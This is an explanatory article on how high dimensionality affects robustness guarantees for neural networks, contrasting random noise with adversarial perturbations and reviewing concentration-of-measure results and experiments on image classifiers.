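# When high dimensionality helps and when it hurts safety guarantees for neural networks

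## Distances, angles and guarantees in high-dimensional spaces

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its behaviour depends on a third list, the weights, which training adjusts in small steps using a large collection of examples. The input, the weights and the network's intermediate results are each a point in a space with many coordinates. The number of coordinates is the space's dimension, d, which ranges from about a thousand for a small picture to many billions for the weights of a large language model.

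In high-dimensional spaces, random vectors all have nearly the same length, are almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, and rarely land in a small region. Researchers use these facts to argue about safety in two opposite ways. One argument is that random noise, or a random change to the weights, should do no harm because it will almost surely miss the few directions that matter. The other is that a network's mistakes, however rare, should lie close to almost every input. Both arguments use true theorems, but they also depend heavily on further assumptions.

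### What changes, and where

The input to a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection is usually a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. With three values per pixel, the picture is a point in a space of dimension d = 150,528. Changing the picture means adding a number, usually a small one, to each value.

An activation is the vector that a network computes at one of its inner layers for a given input. A language model splits text into short pieces and computes an activation for each piece at every layer. In mid-sized open models, these vectors commonly have 4,096 dimensions. Engineers can change a model's behaviour without retraining it by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs, for instance to make the model refuse more or fewer requests.

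Each point in weight space represents a whole network. Adding noise to the weights, rounding them to save memory, or fine-tuning the network moves it to a different point. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples.

In all three spaces, the size of a change matters less than how its direction is chosen. A random perturbation has a direction drawn without regard to the network. In an adversarial perturbation, the direction is chosen to alter the network's output, usually using gradients, which give the direction of fastest change. Fine-tuning may involve no harmful intent, but gradients still determine its direction, so results about random weight changes do not automatically apply to it.

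### The length of a random vector

Suppose the d coordinates of a noise vector are drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the vector is the sum of the d squared coordinates. Each square is σ² on average, so the sum is dσ² on average. The standard deviation of the sum is σ²√(2d), which grows much more slowly with d than the average does. Taking the square root gives a length close to σ√d, with a spread of about 0.7σ whatever the dimension.

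Noise has a length of 64σ for an activation with d = 4,096 and 388σ for the ImageNet picture, give or take 0.7σ in both cases. Nearly all the draws lie in a thin shell around the origin, although the most likely value of each coordinate is zero.

This also holds for many distributions other than the Gaussian. Klartag and Lehec (2025), in *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling*, proved that the spread of the length stays below the same constant in every dimension for all log-concave distributions with mean zero and unit variance in every direction. Log-concave distributions include the Gaussians and the uniform distribution on any convex body. Their densities have a single peak, so the theorem does not cover data that fall into separate clusters.

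Shrinking the radius of a d-dimensional ball by a fraction ε leaves (1 − ε)^d of its volume, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) explain in *Mathematics of Data Science* with the image of peeling an orange. In high dimensions, a region can therefore be only slightly smaller than another in every direction and still have almost none of its volume. With d = 4,096, for example, reducing a ball's radius by 0.1% leaves less than 2% of its volume.

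### The angle to a fixed direction

The component of the noise along a direction chosen in advance, given by a vector u of length 1, is the sum of the noise coordinates, each multiplied by the matching coordinate of u. Its variance is σ² times the sum of the squares of u's coordinates. That sum is 1 because u has length 1, so the component is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in any dimension.

The cosine of the angle between the noise and u is the component divided by the length, so its typical size is σ divided by σ√d, or 1/√d. (A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 that they are perpendicular.)

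| Space | d | Length of noise | Typical cosine with a fixed direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour picture, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 55σ | 0.018 |
| Activation of a mid-sized language model | 4,096 | 64σ | 0.016 |
| Colour picture, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388σ | 0.0026 |
| Weights of a language model with 8 billion weights | 8,000,000,000 | 89,000σ | 0.000011 |

Large deviations from these values are extremely rare. With d = 4,096, a cosine of 0.1 is 6.4 times the typical size, and a Gaussian variable exceeds 6.4 standard deviations with a probability of about 8 in 100 billion. The exact probability for a random direction is about 7 in 100 billion. General-purpose bounds are much weaker. Bandeira and colleagues prove one, chosen for its simple argument, that limits the chance of a cosine beyond 0.1 in either direction to about one in a million.

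The calculation assumes that the noise has no preferred direction and that u does not depend on the draw. If the noise varies in only 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, the formula for a direction within those 100 uses 100 instead of 4,096, and the typical cosine rises to 0.1.

It also matters that u is a single direction. If the harmful directions fill a subspace of k dimensions, a random vector has on average a share k/d of its squared length inside it, and Bandeira and colleagues give bounds that keep the actual share close to that average. With k = 400 and d = 4,096, the vector's component in the harmful subspace is about 31% as long as the vector itself. An argument that a random vector will avoid whatever is dangerous in a network therefore depends on how many dangerous directions there are, and that number cannot be derived from geometry alone.

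Two independent noise vectors are also nearly perpendicular, since either one can serve as u. By the Pythagorean theorem, they are about σ√(2d) apart. For the same reason, a d-dimensional space can contain far more than d nearly perpendicular directions.

### Two ways to measure a change

So far "length" has meant Euclidean length, or the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. Research on small changes to images also uses the l-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. An l-infinity limit of 0.03 on changes to an image lets every pixel value change by up to 0.03.

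The l2 norm of a change lies between its l-infinity norm and √d times its l-infinity norm. It reaches the lower bound when only one coordinate changes and the upper bound when every coordinate changes by the same amount. In high dimension, the factor √d is large enough to cause confusion. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, √d is about 388. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each can move by 8/255 (about 0.031), a common limit in the literature, the change can have an l2 norm of up to about 12. An l2 norm of 0.5 spread evenly over the same picture moves each value by only 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

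Gaussian noise falls between these extremes. On the ImageNet picture its l2 norm is 388σ, while its largest coordinate is typically about 4.6σ.

An l2 distance therefore means little unless the dimension is also given. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by using the mean square error, which is the squared l2 norm divided by d. If the l2 distance stays fixed while the image resolution increases, the mean square error goes to zero. A theorem can thus guarantee a failure at "vanishing" distance per pixel even though the l2 distance does not shrink.

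### Concentration of measure

The alarming arguments rest on a property called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all of the probability lies close to any set that holds a fair share of it. To make this exact, take a set A with probability of at least one half and write A(ε) for all points within distance ε of A. The concentration function α(ε) is the largest probability that can remain outside A(ε), over every possible choice of A:

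α(ε) = sup { 1 − μ(A(ε)) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2 }

Here μ is the probability of a set, and sup is the largest value (strictly, the least upper bound). If α(ε) is tiny, then for any half of the space, nearly every point is within ε of that half.

For example, suppose the distribution is Gaussian noise with σ = 1, and let A be the half of the space where the first coordinate is zero or less. A point lies further than ε from A exactly when its first coordinate exceeds ε, which for ε = 3 happens with probability 0.13%. An isoperimetric inequality, which is a theorem on how small the neighbourhood of a set of given probability can be, shows that this probability is no higher for any other set of probability one half. So α(3) is 0.13% in every dimension. In the dimension of an ImageNet picture, typical points of this distribution lie 388 from the origin and about 549 from one another, but all but about one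 in 740 of them lie within 3 of any given set of probability one half.

The reassuring fact about angles and this alarming one have the same cause. Random vectors are long, but they extend only about σ along any single direction. A random push of length σ√d therefore barely moves a point towards a flat boundary, while a deliberate push of a few σ straight at the boundary is enough to cross it.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) applies concentration of measure to classifiers in general. It proves that when the input distribution has this property, most inputs lie near the error set, which is the set of all inputs the classifier gets wrong. The paper lists many such distributions, including the uniform distributions on the sphere and the cube.

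However, concentration of measure depends on the distribution and the distance metric, not just on d. For example, data in a million dimensions could form two equally likely clusters with a wide gap between them. If A is one cluster, the other lies outside A(ε) for every ε smaller than the gap, so α(ε) stays at one half over that range.

### What counts as a guarantee

People who call a network "robust" may mean quite different things. An average-case guarantee bounds how often failures occur under a stated probability distribution. The figure of 8 in 100 billion above is of this kind, so it applies to directions drawn at random but not to a direction that someone picked.

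A worst-case guarantee is a proof that no failure exists within a stated set of changes, such as all changes to a picture with an l2 norm below 0.5. The distance the proof covers, called the certified radius, is a lower bound on the margin, which is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the network's decision changes. Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a failed attack does not replace a proof, because the attacker may have searched badly.

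Many published results combine worst-case and average-case guarantees. For example, a paper might report that 70% of test images have a certified radius of at least 0.5. The guarantee covers every change within the certified radius of an image, but the 70% is an average over the test set and may not hold for images from another source.

Evidence from random tests is weaker than either. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so n draws without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes how medical reviewers apply the same rule, for samples of more than 30 people, to side effects that never appeared in a trial.

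Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to safety tests in which testers send a language model adversarial prompts and count the harmful replies. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% at the 5% error level takes 299 prompts with no harmful replies, and existing public test sets are easily larger than that. Kaur then capped the test at 100,000 prompts and found that, for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result would not halve the odds of that rate against a rate half as large. These figures assume roughly independent trials, and a clean result carries over to real use only if the test prompts resemble what users will send.

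The same network can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Suppose a language model with 4,096-dimensional activations misbehaves only when the steering vector has a cosine above 0.1 with one particular direction. Testers who try 1,000 random steering vectors will almost certainly see no failures, and may conclude that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. The geometry gives a much stronger average-case guarantee, a failure rate of 8 in 100 billion. Matching that by testing alone would take some 40 billion random vectors without a failure. No worst-case guarantee over all steering vectors is possible, because a vector along the bad direction always fails. Anyone who cites high dimension as a reason to trust or distrust a network therefore needs to specify which of these claims the argument supports.

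## Why random noise misses what an attacker finds

An image classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions with different labels, separated by decision boundaries. A picture's margin, written ε here, is its distance to the nearest boundary. An attacker who knows the shortest way across needs a change only as long as the margin. Random noise usually has to be far longer to change the label, and how much longer depends on the dimension and the shape of the boundary.

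### A flat boundary

If the boundary is flat around the picture, only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters. For noise of length δ in a random direction, that part is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation δ/√d. The noise crosses the boundary when this part exceeds ε, so the probability of crossing is about

Φ(−ε√d/δ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

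For a 32 by 32 colour picture, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. Noise ten times as long as the margin moves the picture across the boundary only if its component towards the boundary exceeds 5.5 standard deviations, which happens in about 1.5 of every 100 million draws. For a one-in-six chance of crossing, the noise must be 55 times as long as the margin. For a 224 by 224 picture, it must be 388 times as long. The chance never reaches one half, however long the noise is, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary.

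The precise recipe for the noise hardly matters. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives the same Gaussian, in the limit of large d, for noise spread uniformly over a ball. For that kind of noise, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a bound that holds in every dimension. If a point lies at distance ε from a flat boundary and the ball has radius δ ≥ ε, the probability of crossing is at most

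½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2)

With d = 3,072 and δ = 10ε, this gives about 1 in 10 million, roughly seven times the Gaussian estimate. The term in brackets is less than 1, so for a fixed ratio of noise to margin, the probability falls exponentially as d grows. A tester using random noise therefore needs exponentially many draws to expect one failure. The theorem holds for any data distribution, because the picture is fixed and only the noise is random.

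### The paradox of apparent stability

Sutton and colleagues give this name to four properties that can occur together:

- The classifier is accurate.
- Large random perturbations rarely change its answer on a typical input.
- A very small adversarial perturbation changes its answer on almost any input.
- Anyone who can compute the gradient of the loss (the error score that training minimises) can find that perturbation.

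Their simplest model has all four. It draws each of two classes from a ball of radius 1, with the centres 2ε apart, and the classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between the centres. In high dimension, the classifier can be accurate even when ε is small and the balls seem to overlap almost entirely, because nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to any given plane through its centre. Most points of each class therefore lie about ε from the boundary, on the correct side.

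With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the distance from a data point to the boundary is typically 0.05, give or take 0.01, and for uniform data the theorem bounds the error rate below 2 in a million. A push of 0.1 straight at the boundary changes the label of nearly every point, but random noise of length 0.5 typically moves a point towards or away from the boundary by only 0.005. A push that carries one point clearly over the boundary will very probably also carry over another point with the same label.

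Sutton and colleagues extend these results to boundaries that are warped planes with a limited slope, and to arbitrary data distributions. The general bounds are more complicated because they depend on how far the boundary deviates from the plane and how much of the data lies near it.

### Two thousand draws per picture

The same group then measured the effect in trained networks. They trained a small convolutional network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour pictures in ten classes. For each correctly classified picture, they computed the gradient of the loss once, moved along it in 256 equal steps up to a length of 5, and recorded the shortest change that altered the label. To each picture whose label this attack changed, they then added 2,000 random noise vectors, with lengths up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the attack. They counted a picture as vulnerable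 to noise if any of the 2,000 vectors changed its label.

They repeated this on German traffic signs and, for ImageNet, on two pretrained networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, using 20,480 images. The last column below shows what the flat-boundary formula gives for 2,000 draws, with the attack's length as the margin.

| Test pictures | d | Open to attack | Flipped by noise at 2× | At 5× | At 10× | Flat-boundary formula at 10× |
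| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% | 0.003% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% | 0.02% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% | effectively 0 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% | effectively 0 |

(The noise columns are shares of the pictures open to attack. The CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign figures are medians over several pairs of classes.)

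The qualitative prediction holds well. Noise five times as long as a successful attack almost never changes the label, and the ImageNet networks, which have about 50 times as many input dimensions, are much more robust to noise than the CIFAR-10 networks. Even the 41% overstates how often noise succeeds, because it counts an image if just one of 2,000 draws changes the label. At ten times the attack's length, 83 of the 2,000 draws changed the label for one picture of a cat, and only 4 did for one picture of an aeroplane.

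The formula greatly underestimates how often random noise succeeds. For CIFAR-10, with noise ten times the attack's length, it predicts about a 3 in 100,000 chance that any of the 2,000 draws succeeds, but the measured share is four in ten. At five times the attack's length, it predicts a chance of less than 1 in 10²⁴, but the measured share is 2.6%.

### Why real networks are less stable than the formula

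Part of the gap probably comes from the attack. It moves in a straight line along the gradient at the original picture, so its length is only an upper bound on the margin. The formula is extremely sensitive to an overestimate of the margin. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a flat boundary, 2,000 draws have an even chance of producing at least one flip when the noise is about 16 times as long as the margin. If the attack is 60% longer than the margin, noise ten times as long as the attack reaches that ratio. The probability of a flip per draw is then 3.5 in 10,000, compared with 1.5 in 100 million if the attack's length equals the margin. An attack is 60% too long if the gradient points about 52 degrees away from the shortest route to the boundary.

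Some independent evidence suggests that the gradient at the picture is a poor guide farther from it. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and act as a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted these regions along straight lines from an input and found significantly more of them in the direction of a one-step gradient attack than in a random direction. The gradient can therefore change at many points along a straight-line attack, though the count doesn't measure how much it changes.

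The step size adds another, smaller error. Sutton and colleagues tried lengths about 0.02 apart, so the recorded attack on a picture whose margin is 0.002 is about ten times too long. This may explain some of the few pictures that random noise flips at twice the recorded attack's length or less.

The boundary may also be curved. Noise ten times as long as the attack reaches places where a boundary that looked flat near the picture may have bent towards it. If the boundary bends towards the picture in every direction with a radius of curvature R, it comes closer by about δ²/2R at distance δ. For CIFAR-10, mild curvature, with R about 130 times the margin, is enough to produce the even chance of a flip without any error in the attack.

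For ImageNet, curvature looks like the better explanation. For 2,000 random draws to have an even chance of producing a flip, the attack's perturbation would have to be about 11 times as long as necessary. That is hard to believe of a gradient method, even for only 2.5% of the pictures. A decision boundary with a radius of curvature of about 55 margins would have the same effect. No one has separated the effects of curvature and overlong perturbations in these experiments. Repeating them with a stronger attack that refines its direction step by step would show how much of the gap remains.

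Noise this long also changes the image drastically. In the cat picture, it moved each pixel value by about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the experimenters did not clip the values back into the valid range before classifying. A formula based on the boundary's local shape unsurprisingly fails for changes this large.

### Attackers who control part of the input

An attacker who can use only some directions falls between pure noise and a free choice of direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, call this semi-random noise. The attacker searches a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space for the shortest change that alters the label. For a flat boundary, they prove that this change is, with high probability, about √(d/m) times as long as the margin.

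The direction that leads straight to the boundary has only about m/d of its squared length inside a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The best direction in the subspace therefore approaches the boundary at about √(m/d) of the full rate, so the distance to the boundary grows by a factor of about √(d/m). This factor is 1 when m = d and about √d when m = 1, which is the result for pure noise, though its value in that case varies a lot from one draw to the next.

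Because of the square root, an attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only 10 times as long as the margin, which may still be too small to notice. For an ImageNet picture, random noise must be about 388 times as long as the margin, but an attacker who controls just ten random dimensions needs a change only about 123 times as long. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues built the change entirely from shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". These copies spanned a subspace with only 1/228 as many dimensions as the picture, yet a combination of them too faint to see made the network label the picture a pineapple.

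Their measurements agree closely with the rule. On four networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they compared the length of the subspace attack with √(d/m) times the length of the unrestricted attack, over 1,000 pictures each. The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 as the subspace shrank from all dimensions to 1% of them.

This conflicts less with the CIFAR-10 noise results than it seems to. The ratio compares the lengths of two attacks, so if both are too long by the same factor, the error cancels. The ratio is also an average over typical pictures, whereas the chance that one of 2,000 noise draws succeeds depends on the far tail of a Gaussian, where small errors in the margin greatly change that chance.

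Fawzi and colleagues prove a similar result for curved boundaries, provided the radius of curvature is at least 5d/m times the margin, multiplied by a further constant. The radius must therefore be at least 500 times the margin for a 1% subspace, and more than 750,000 times the margin for pure noise on an ImageNet picture. They could not measure curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries. The slices looked nearly flat except where regions of different classes met, and they were flat enough to meet the condition for subspaces of about 0.1% of the dimensions. The theorem for pure noise may apply to real networks, but this evidence does not establish that it does.

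In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea with a stronger, multi-step attack. They let the attacker change a random subset of the pixel values and recorded how often the attack succeeded at each size limit. For limits on l2 length, the curves for different subsets almost coincide once the limit is multiplied by √(m/d), which agrees with Fawzi and colleagues. Success dropped sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values. Restricting the attacker to part of the input therefore gives less protection than the share of protected values suggests. Both studies chose their subspaces at random, and an attacker who can choose which part of the input to control will usually do better.

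### Limits on each pixel value

High dimension helps the attacker even more when the limit applies to each pixel value separately, as an l-infinity limit does. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by the limit c and lowers every other value by c. No change then cancels another, so with d inputs and weights of average size w, the output increases by c·w·d. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of their effects cancel, and the output changes by an amount of order c·w·√d.

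*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrects one part of this argument. Engineers usually start training with weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√d, to keep the size of the output steady. The effect of the attack then grows as √d rather than d, and the effect of random signs does not grow. The paper proves the √d growth for most standard architectures before training. In its experiments, the growth persisted after training unless strong regularisation (a penalty on large gradients) suppressed it.

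For a unit with 150,528 inputs and normally distributed weights scaled so that the weight vector has length 1, changing each input by 8/255 shifts the output by about 9.7 if an attacker chooses the signs and by about 0.03 if the signs are random. An attack with an l2 length of 1 shifts the output by 1 in any dimension. The shift grows with dimension under l-infinity only because a change of fixed l-infinity size has an l2 length that grows as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the growth is the same under either norm if the l2 limit also increases as √d.

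Restricting how many pixel values an attacker can change can be quite effective against l-infinity attacks. Each value contributes separately to the attack, so an attacker who controls 1% of the values has 1% of the effect and needs 100 times the limit to achieve the same effect. Godfrey and colleagues found this linear rule for l-infinity attacks in all three of their networks. If the limit is 8/255, 100 times that is more than the full range of a pixel value.

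A related prediction is that higher resolution makes attacks less visible. If the l2 margin stayed the same while the resolution grew from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400, the mean square error of the smallest attack would fall 39-fold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured a 15-fold fall on one image collection and a fall of less than 6-fold on another. The error fell less than a fixed margin implies because the l2 length of the attacks they found grew, by a factor of about 1.6 on the first collection and 2.6 on the second.

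### Noise in training

If noise rarely reaches the boundary, training on noisy pictures should do little to move it. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a one-step gradient attack that could change each pixel value by 0.25. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of the attacked pictures. The error was 86.2% after training with noise that randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 0.25, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn evenly from the range -0.25 to 0.25. Training on attacked pictures reduced the error to 17.9%, though only against this one kind of attack.

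Sutton and colleagues tried much larger noise on CIFAR-10. Noise with a length of up to 3.2 changed little, but noise with a length of up to 32, which moves each pixel value by about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, lowered test accuracy on aeroplanes against cars from 96% to 85%. It also lowered the share of correctly classified pictures open to attack from 87% to 71%. For cars against birds, accuracy fell from 97% to 90%, but the share open to attack rose from 86% to 98%, and the average length of a successful attack fell from 1.35 to 0.69.

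Even the apparent improvement for aeroplanes and cars is doubtful. The share of pictures open to attack is measured only among those the network still classifies correctly. The pictures it starts to misclassify after noise training are probably those nearest the boundary, which were the easiest to attack. Excluding them can make the remaining pictures look more robust even if none has gained a larger margin.

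### When noise does find the weakness

Sutton and colleagues also constructed a case in which random noise exposes the fragility. They cut a ball in half, gave the halves different labels and put the decision boundary on the cut, with no gap between the classes. The chance that random noise changes a label does not vanish as d grows. For large d it is about arctan(δ)/π, where δ is the length of the noise divided by the radius of the ball. This is about 3% when δ = 0.1 and 25% when δ = 1.

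The flat-boundary formula explains why. In a ball of radius 1, a typical point lies about 1/√d from the boundary, and noise of length δ moves it towards or away from the boundary by about δ/√d. Both distances shrink at the same rate as d grows, so the noise length needed to cross the boundary doesn't depend on the dimension. The attacker still needs a change about √d times shorter than the noise, but the margin is small enough here that moderate noise can cross it too.

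If a gap of fixed width separates the classes, the chance of a random flip again falls exponentially with d. Sutton and colleagues conclude that this margin hides the weakness. Noise exposes a classifier with no margin, but one with a small fixed margin passes the noise test while remaining easy to attack.

### What a noise test supports

A noise test can support a claim about noise of the kind and size tested. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) describes a simple one. The test adds Gaussian noise of a given strength to the test inputs many times, records the network's mean squared error each time, and reports a value that the error stays below with 95% probability. It treats the network as a black box and works for any strength of noise. The largest experiment in the paper used 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Such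 a test is useful for a system whose main problem is a noisy sensor.

A claim that a model tolerates most random perturbations is an average-case guarantee, which is comparatively easy to achieve. For a linear model with squared error, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows that tolerating all but a fixed fraction of random perturbations reduces accuracy by an amount that shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the dimension. The accuracy lost by tolerating every perturbation of the same size does not vanish as d grows.

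Inferring a margin from a noise test requires an assumption about the boundary's shape. Suppose none of 2,000 noise draws changes the label of a CIFAR-10 picture, so the failure rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence. If the boundary is flat, the margin is then at least about 5% of the length of the noise. For an ImageNet picture, this lower limit drops to less than 1%. Without the flatness assumption, the test gives no lower limit, because the draws would almost certainly miss a narrow dent in the boundary that takes up one direction in a million. Randomized smoothing, which replaces the classifier with its majority vote over noisy copies of the input, can prove a margin without assuming flatness, but the proof applies to the vote and not to the original network.

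A noise test also doesn't cover the changes that pictures undergo in ordinary use. Blur, a new camera angle or different lighting moves many pixel values together in a pattern, while the noise in these tests has no preferred direction. Earlier experiments found that these ordinary changes can stop an attacked picture from fooling a network. Sutton and colleagues argue from their theorems that random noise is very unlikely to do so, and conclude that ordinary changes and random noise affect image classifiers quite differently.

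## From a small error rate to a nearby error

Even if only a small fraction of noisy inputs fall in the error set, most noisy inputs must lie close to it, whatever its shape. Researchers have used this fact, and similar ones for other distributions, to argue that nearby errors are unavoidable on whole classes of data.

### How volume becomes distance

Suppose an error set E has probability μ under Gaussian noise centred on a picture, with standard deviation σ per pixel value. Now enlarge E by adding every point within distance ε of it. The set grows through its surface, so a set with little surface grows slowly. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which dates from the 1970s, states that among all sets of probability μ, a half-space grows the most slowly. (A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary.) For a half-space the calculation involves only one coordinate, and it gives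 a lower limit for every other set:

probability of lying within ε of E ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ), the inverse normal of μ, is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability μ. It is negative when μ is less than one half.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) applied this to image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies of a picture wrong, the right-hand side reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most this ε.

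If a classifier gets one noisy copy in a billion wrong, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 6σ of an error, because the inverse normal CDF at one in a billion is −6.0. Increasing the distance to 8.3σ raises this lower bound from half to 99%. On an ImageNet picture the noise is 388σ long, so 6σ is about 1.5% of its length.

| Share of noisy copies the classifier gets wrong | Largest possible median distance to an error | Share of the noise's length, CIFAR-10 | Share of the noise's length, ImageNet |
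| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3σ | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 1 in a million | 4.8σ | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0σ | 10.8% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 7.9σ | 14.3% | 2.0% |

The limit in the second column is the same in every dimension, while the noise gets longer as d grows.

### The clean picture at the centre

The inequality limits how far a typical noisy copy can be from the nearest error, but not how far the clean picture can be. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within 392σ of an ImageNet picture and wrong everywhere beyond. The noise has length 388σ, give or take 0.7σ, so about one noisy copy in a billion is misclassified. A typical copy is about 4σ from the nearest error, as the inequality requires, while the clean picture is 392σ from it.

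An attacker usually starts from the clean picture, and the distance from there to the nearest error depends on the shape of the boundary. If the boundary is flat, that distance is exactly −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise strength at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then searched for the nearest error with a multi-step gradient attack. For most pictures, the distance they found was close to the prediction. An adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on attacked pictures, deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

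This agreement is consistent with the large failures of the flat-boundary formula that Sutton and colleagues measured. On CIFAR-10, a 1% error rate corresponds to noise about 24 times as long as the margin. At that length, the formula is much less sensitive to errors in the margin than at the shorter lengths they used.

Individual pictures can still differ from the prediction. In one case, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, but an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

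Ford and colleagues also tested the inequality on noisy images, where it does apply. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture, attacked every copy and recorded the median distance to an error. For all five networks, this distance was close to the theoretical limit. With the same error rates in noise, rearranging the errors could not have put them much farther from the noisy copies.

### Two concentric spheres

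Noisy copies of one picture are an artificial distribution, and proving a similar theorem for the data themselves requires a distribution whose geometry is fully known. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built one from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Half of the points are drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius 1 and half from a sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point came from. A perfect classifier exists, since any concentric sphere with a radius between 1 and 1.3 separates the classes.

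After training on 50 million random points, a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units classified 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere, without an error. By the rule of three, its error rate on the inner sphere was below 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence.

The attack on this network took gradient steps from a random point, rescaling after each step to stay on the same sphere. The true label therefore never changed, and every point the attack reached was a possible data point. The attack still found errors, at a mean distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

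The theorem in the paper explains how both results can hold. On a sphere, the set of given probability that lies farthest from the other points on average is a cap, the part of the sphere cut off by a plane. A single coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d. A cap of probability μ therefore starts at a height of about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d above the equator, and almost all points lie close to the equator. Whatever the model, the mean distance to the nearest error is at most about

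−Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d

With d = 500, this limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, 0.22 for 3 in 10 million and 0.27 for one in a billion. The network's mean distance of 0.18 is not far below the last two limits. Gilmer and colleagues repeated the comparison with 60 networks of three designs, trained on different amounts of data. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the mean distance was close to the limit, even for an eight-layer network with 29 million weights.

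With one of the designs, a trained model was almost perfect on average but wrong in most directions. The model squares its hidden units, so it in effect rotates the input, multiplies each squared coordinate by a coefficient and checks whether the sum exceeds 1. It makes no errors if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the coefficients lay outside that range. A random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the effects of the wrong coefficients average out, and the estimated error rate was about 1 in 10²⁰. An attacker can still cause an error by shifting the point's length into the coordinates whose coefficients are too large.

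The same design reached a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples when it trained on unlimited fresh data. With limited data, it moved away from a perfect solution even when it started at one. The average loss kept falling, but attacks succeeded again within 1,000 training steps.

### What the general theorems assume

Several papers from 2018 extend this reasoning to much wider classes of data. Mahloujifar and colleagues assume only concentration of measure and an error set of probability μ above zero. Their proof uses the concentration function α(b), which bounds the probability that an input lies more than a distance b from any set holding at least half of the probability. If b is large enough that α(b) is less than μ, at least half of the inputs lie within b of an error. Otherwise, the inputs farther away would hold at least half of the probability, and the whole error set would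 lie more than b from them, which is impossible because its probability exceeds α(b). Applying concentration again to the half near an error shows that nearly all inputs lie within some larger distance of one.

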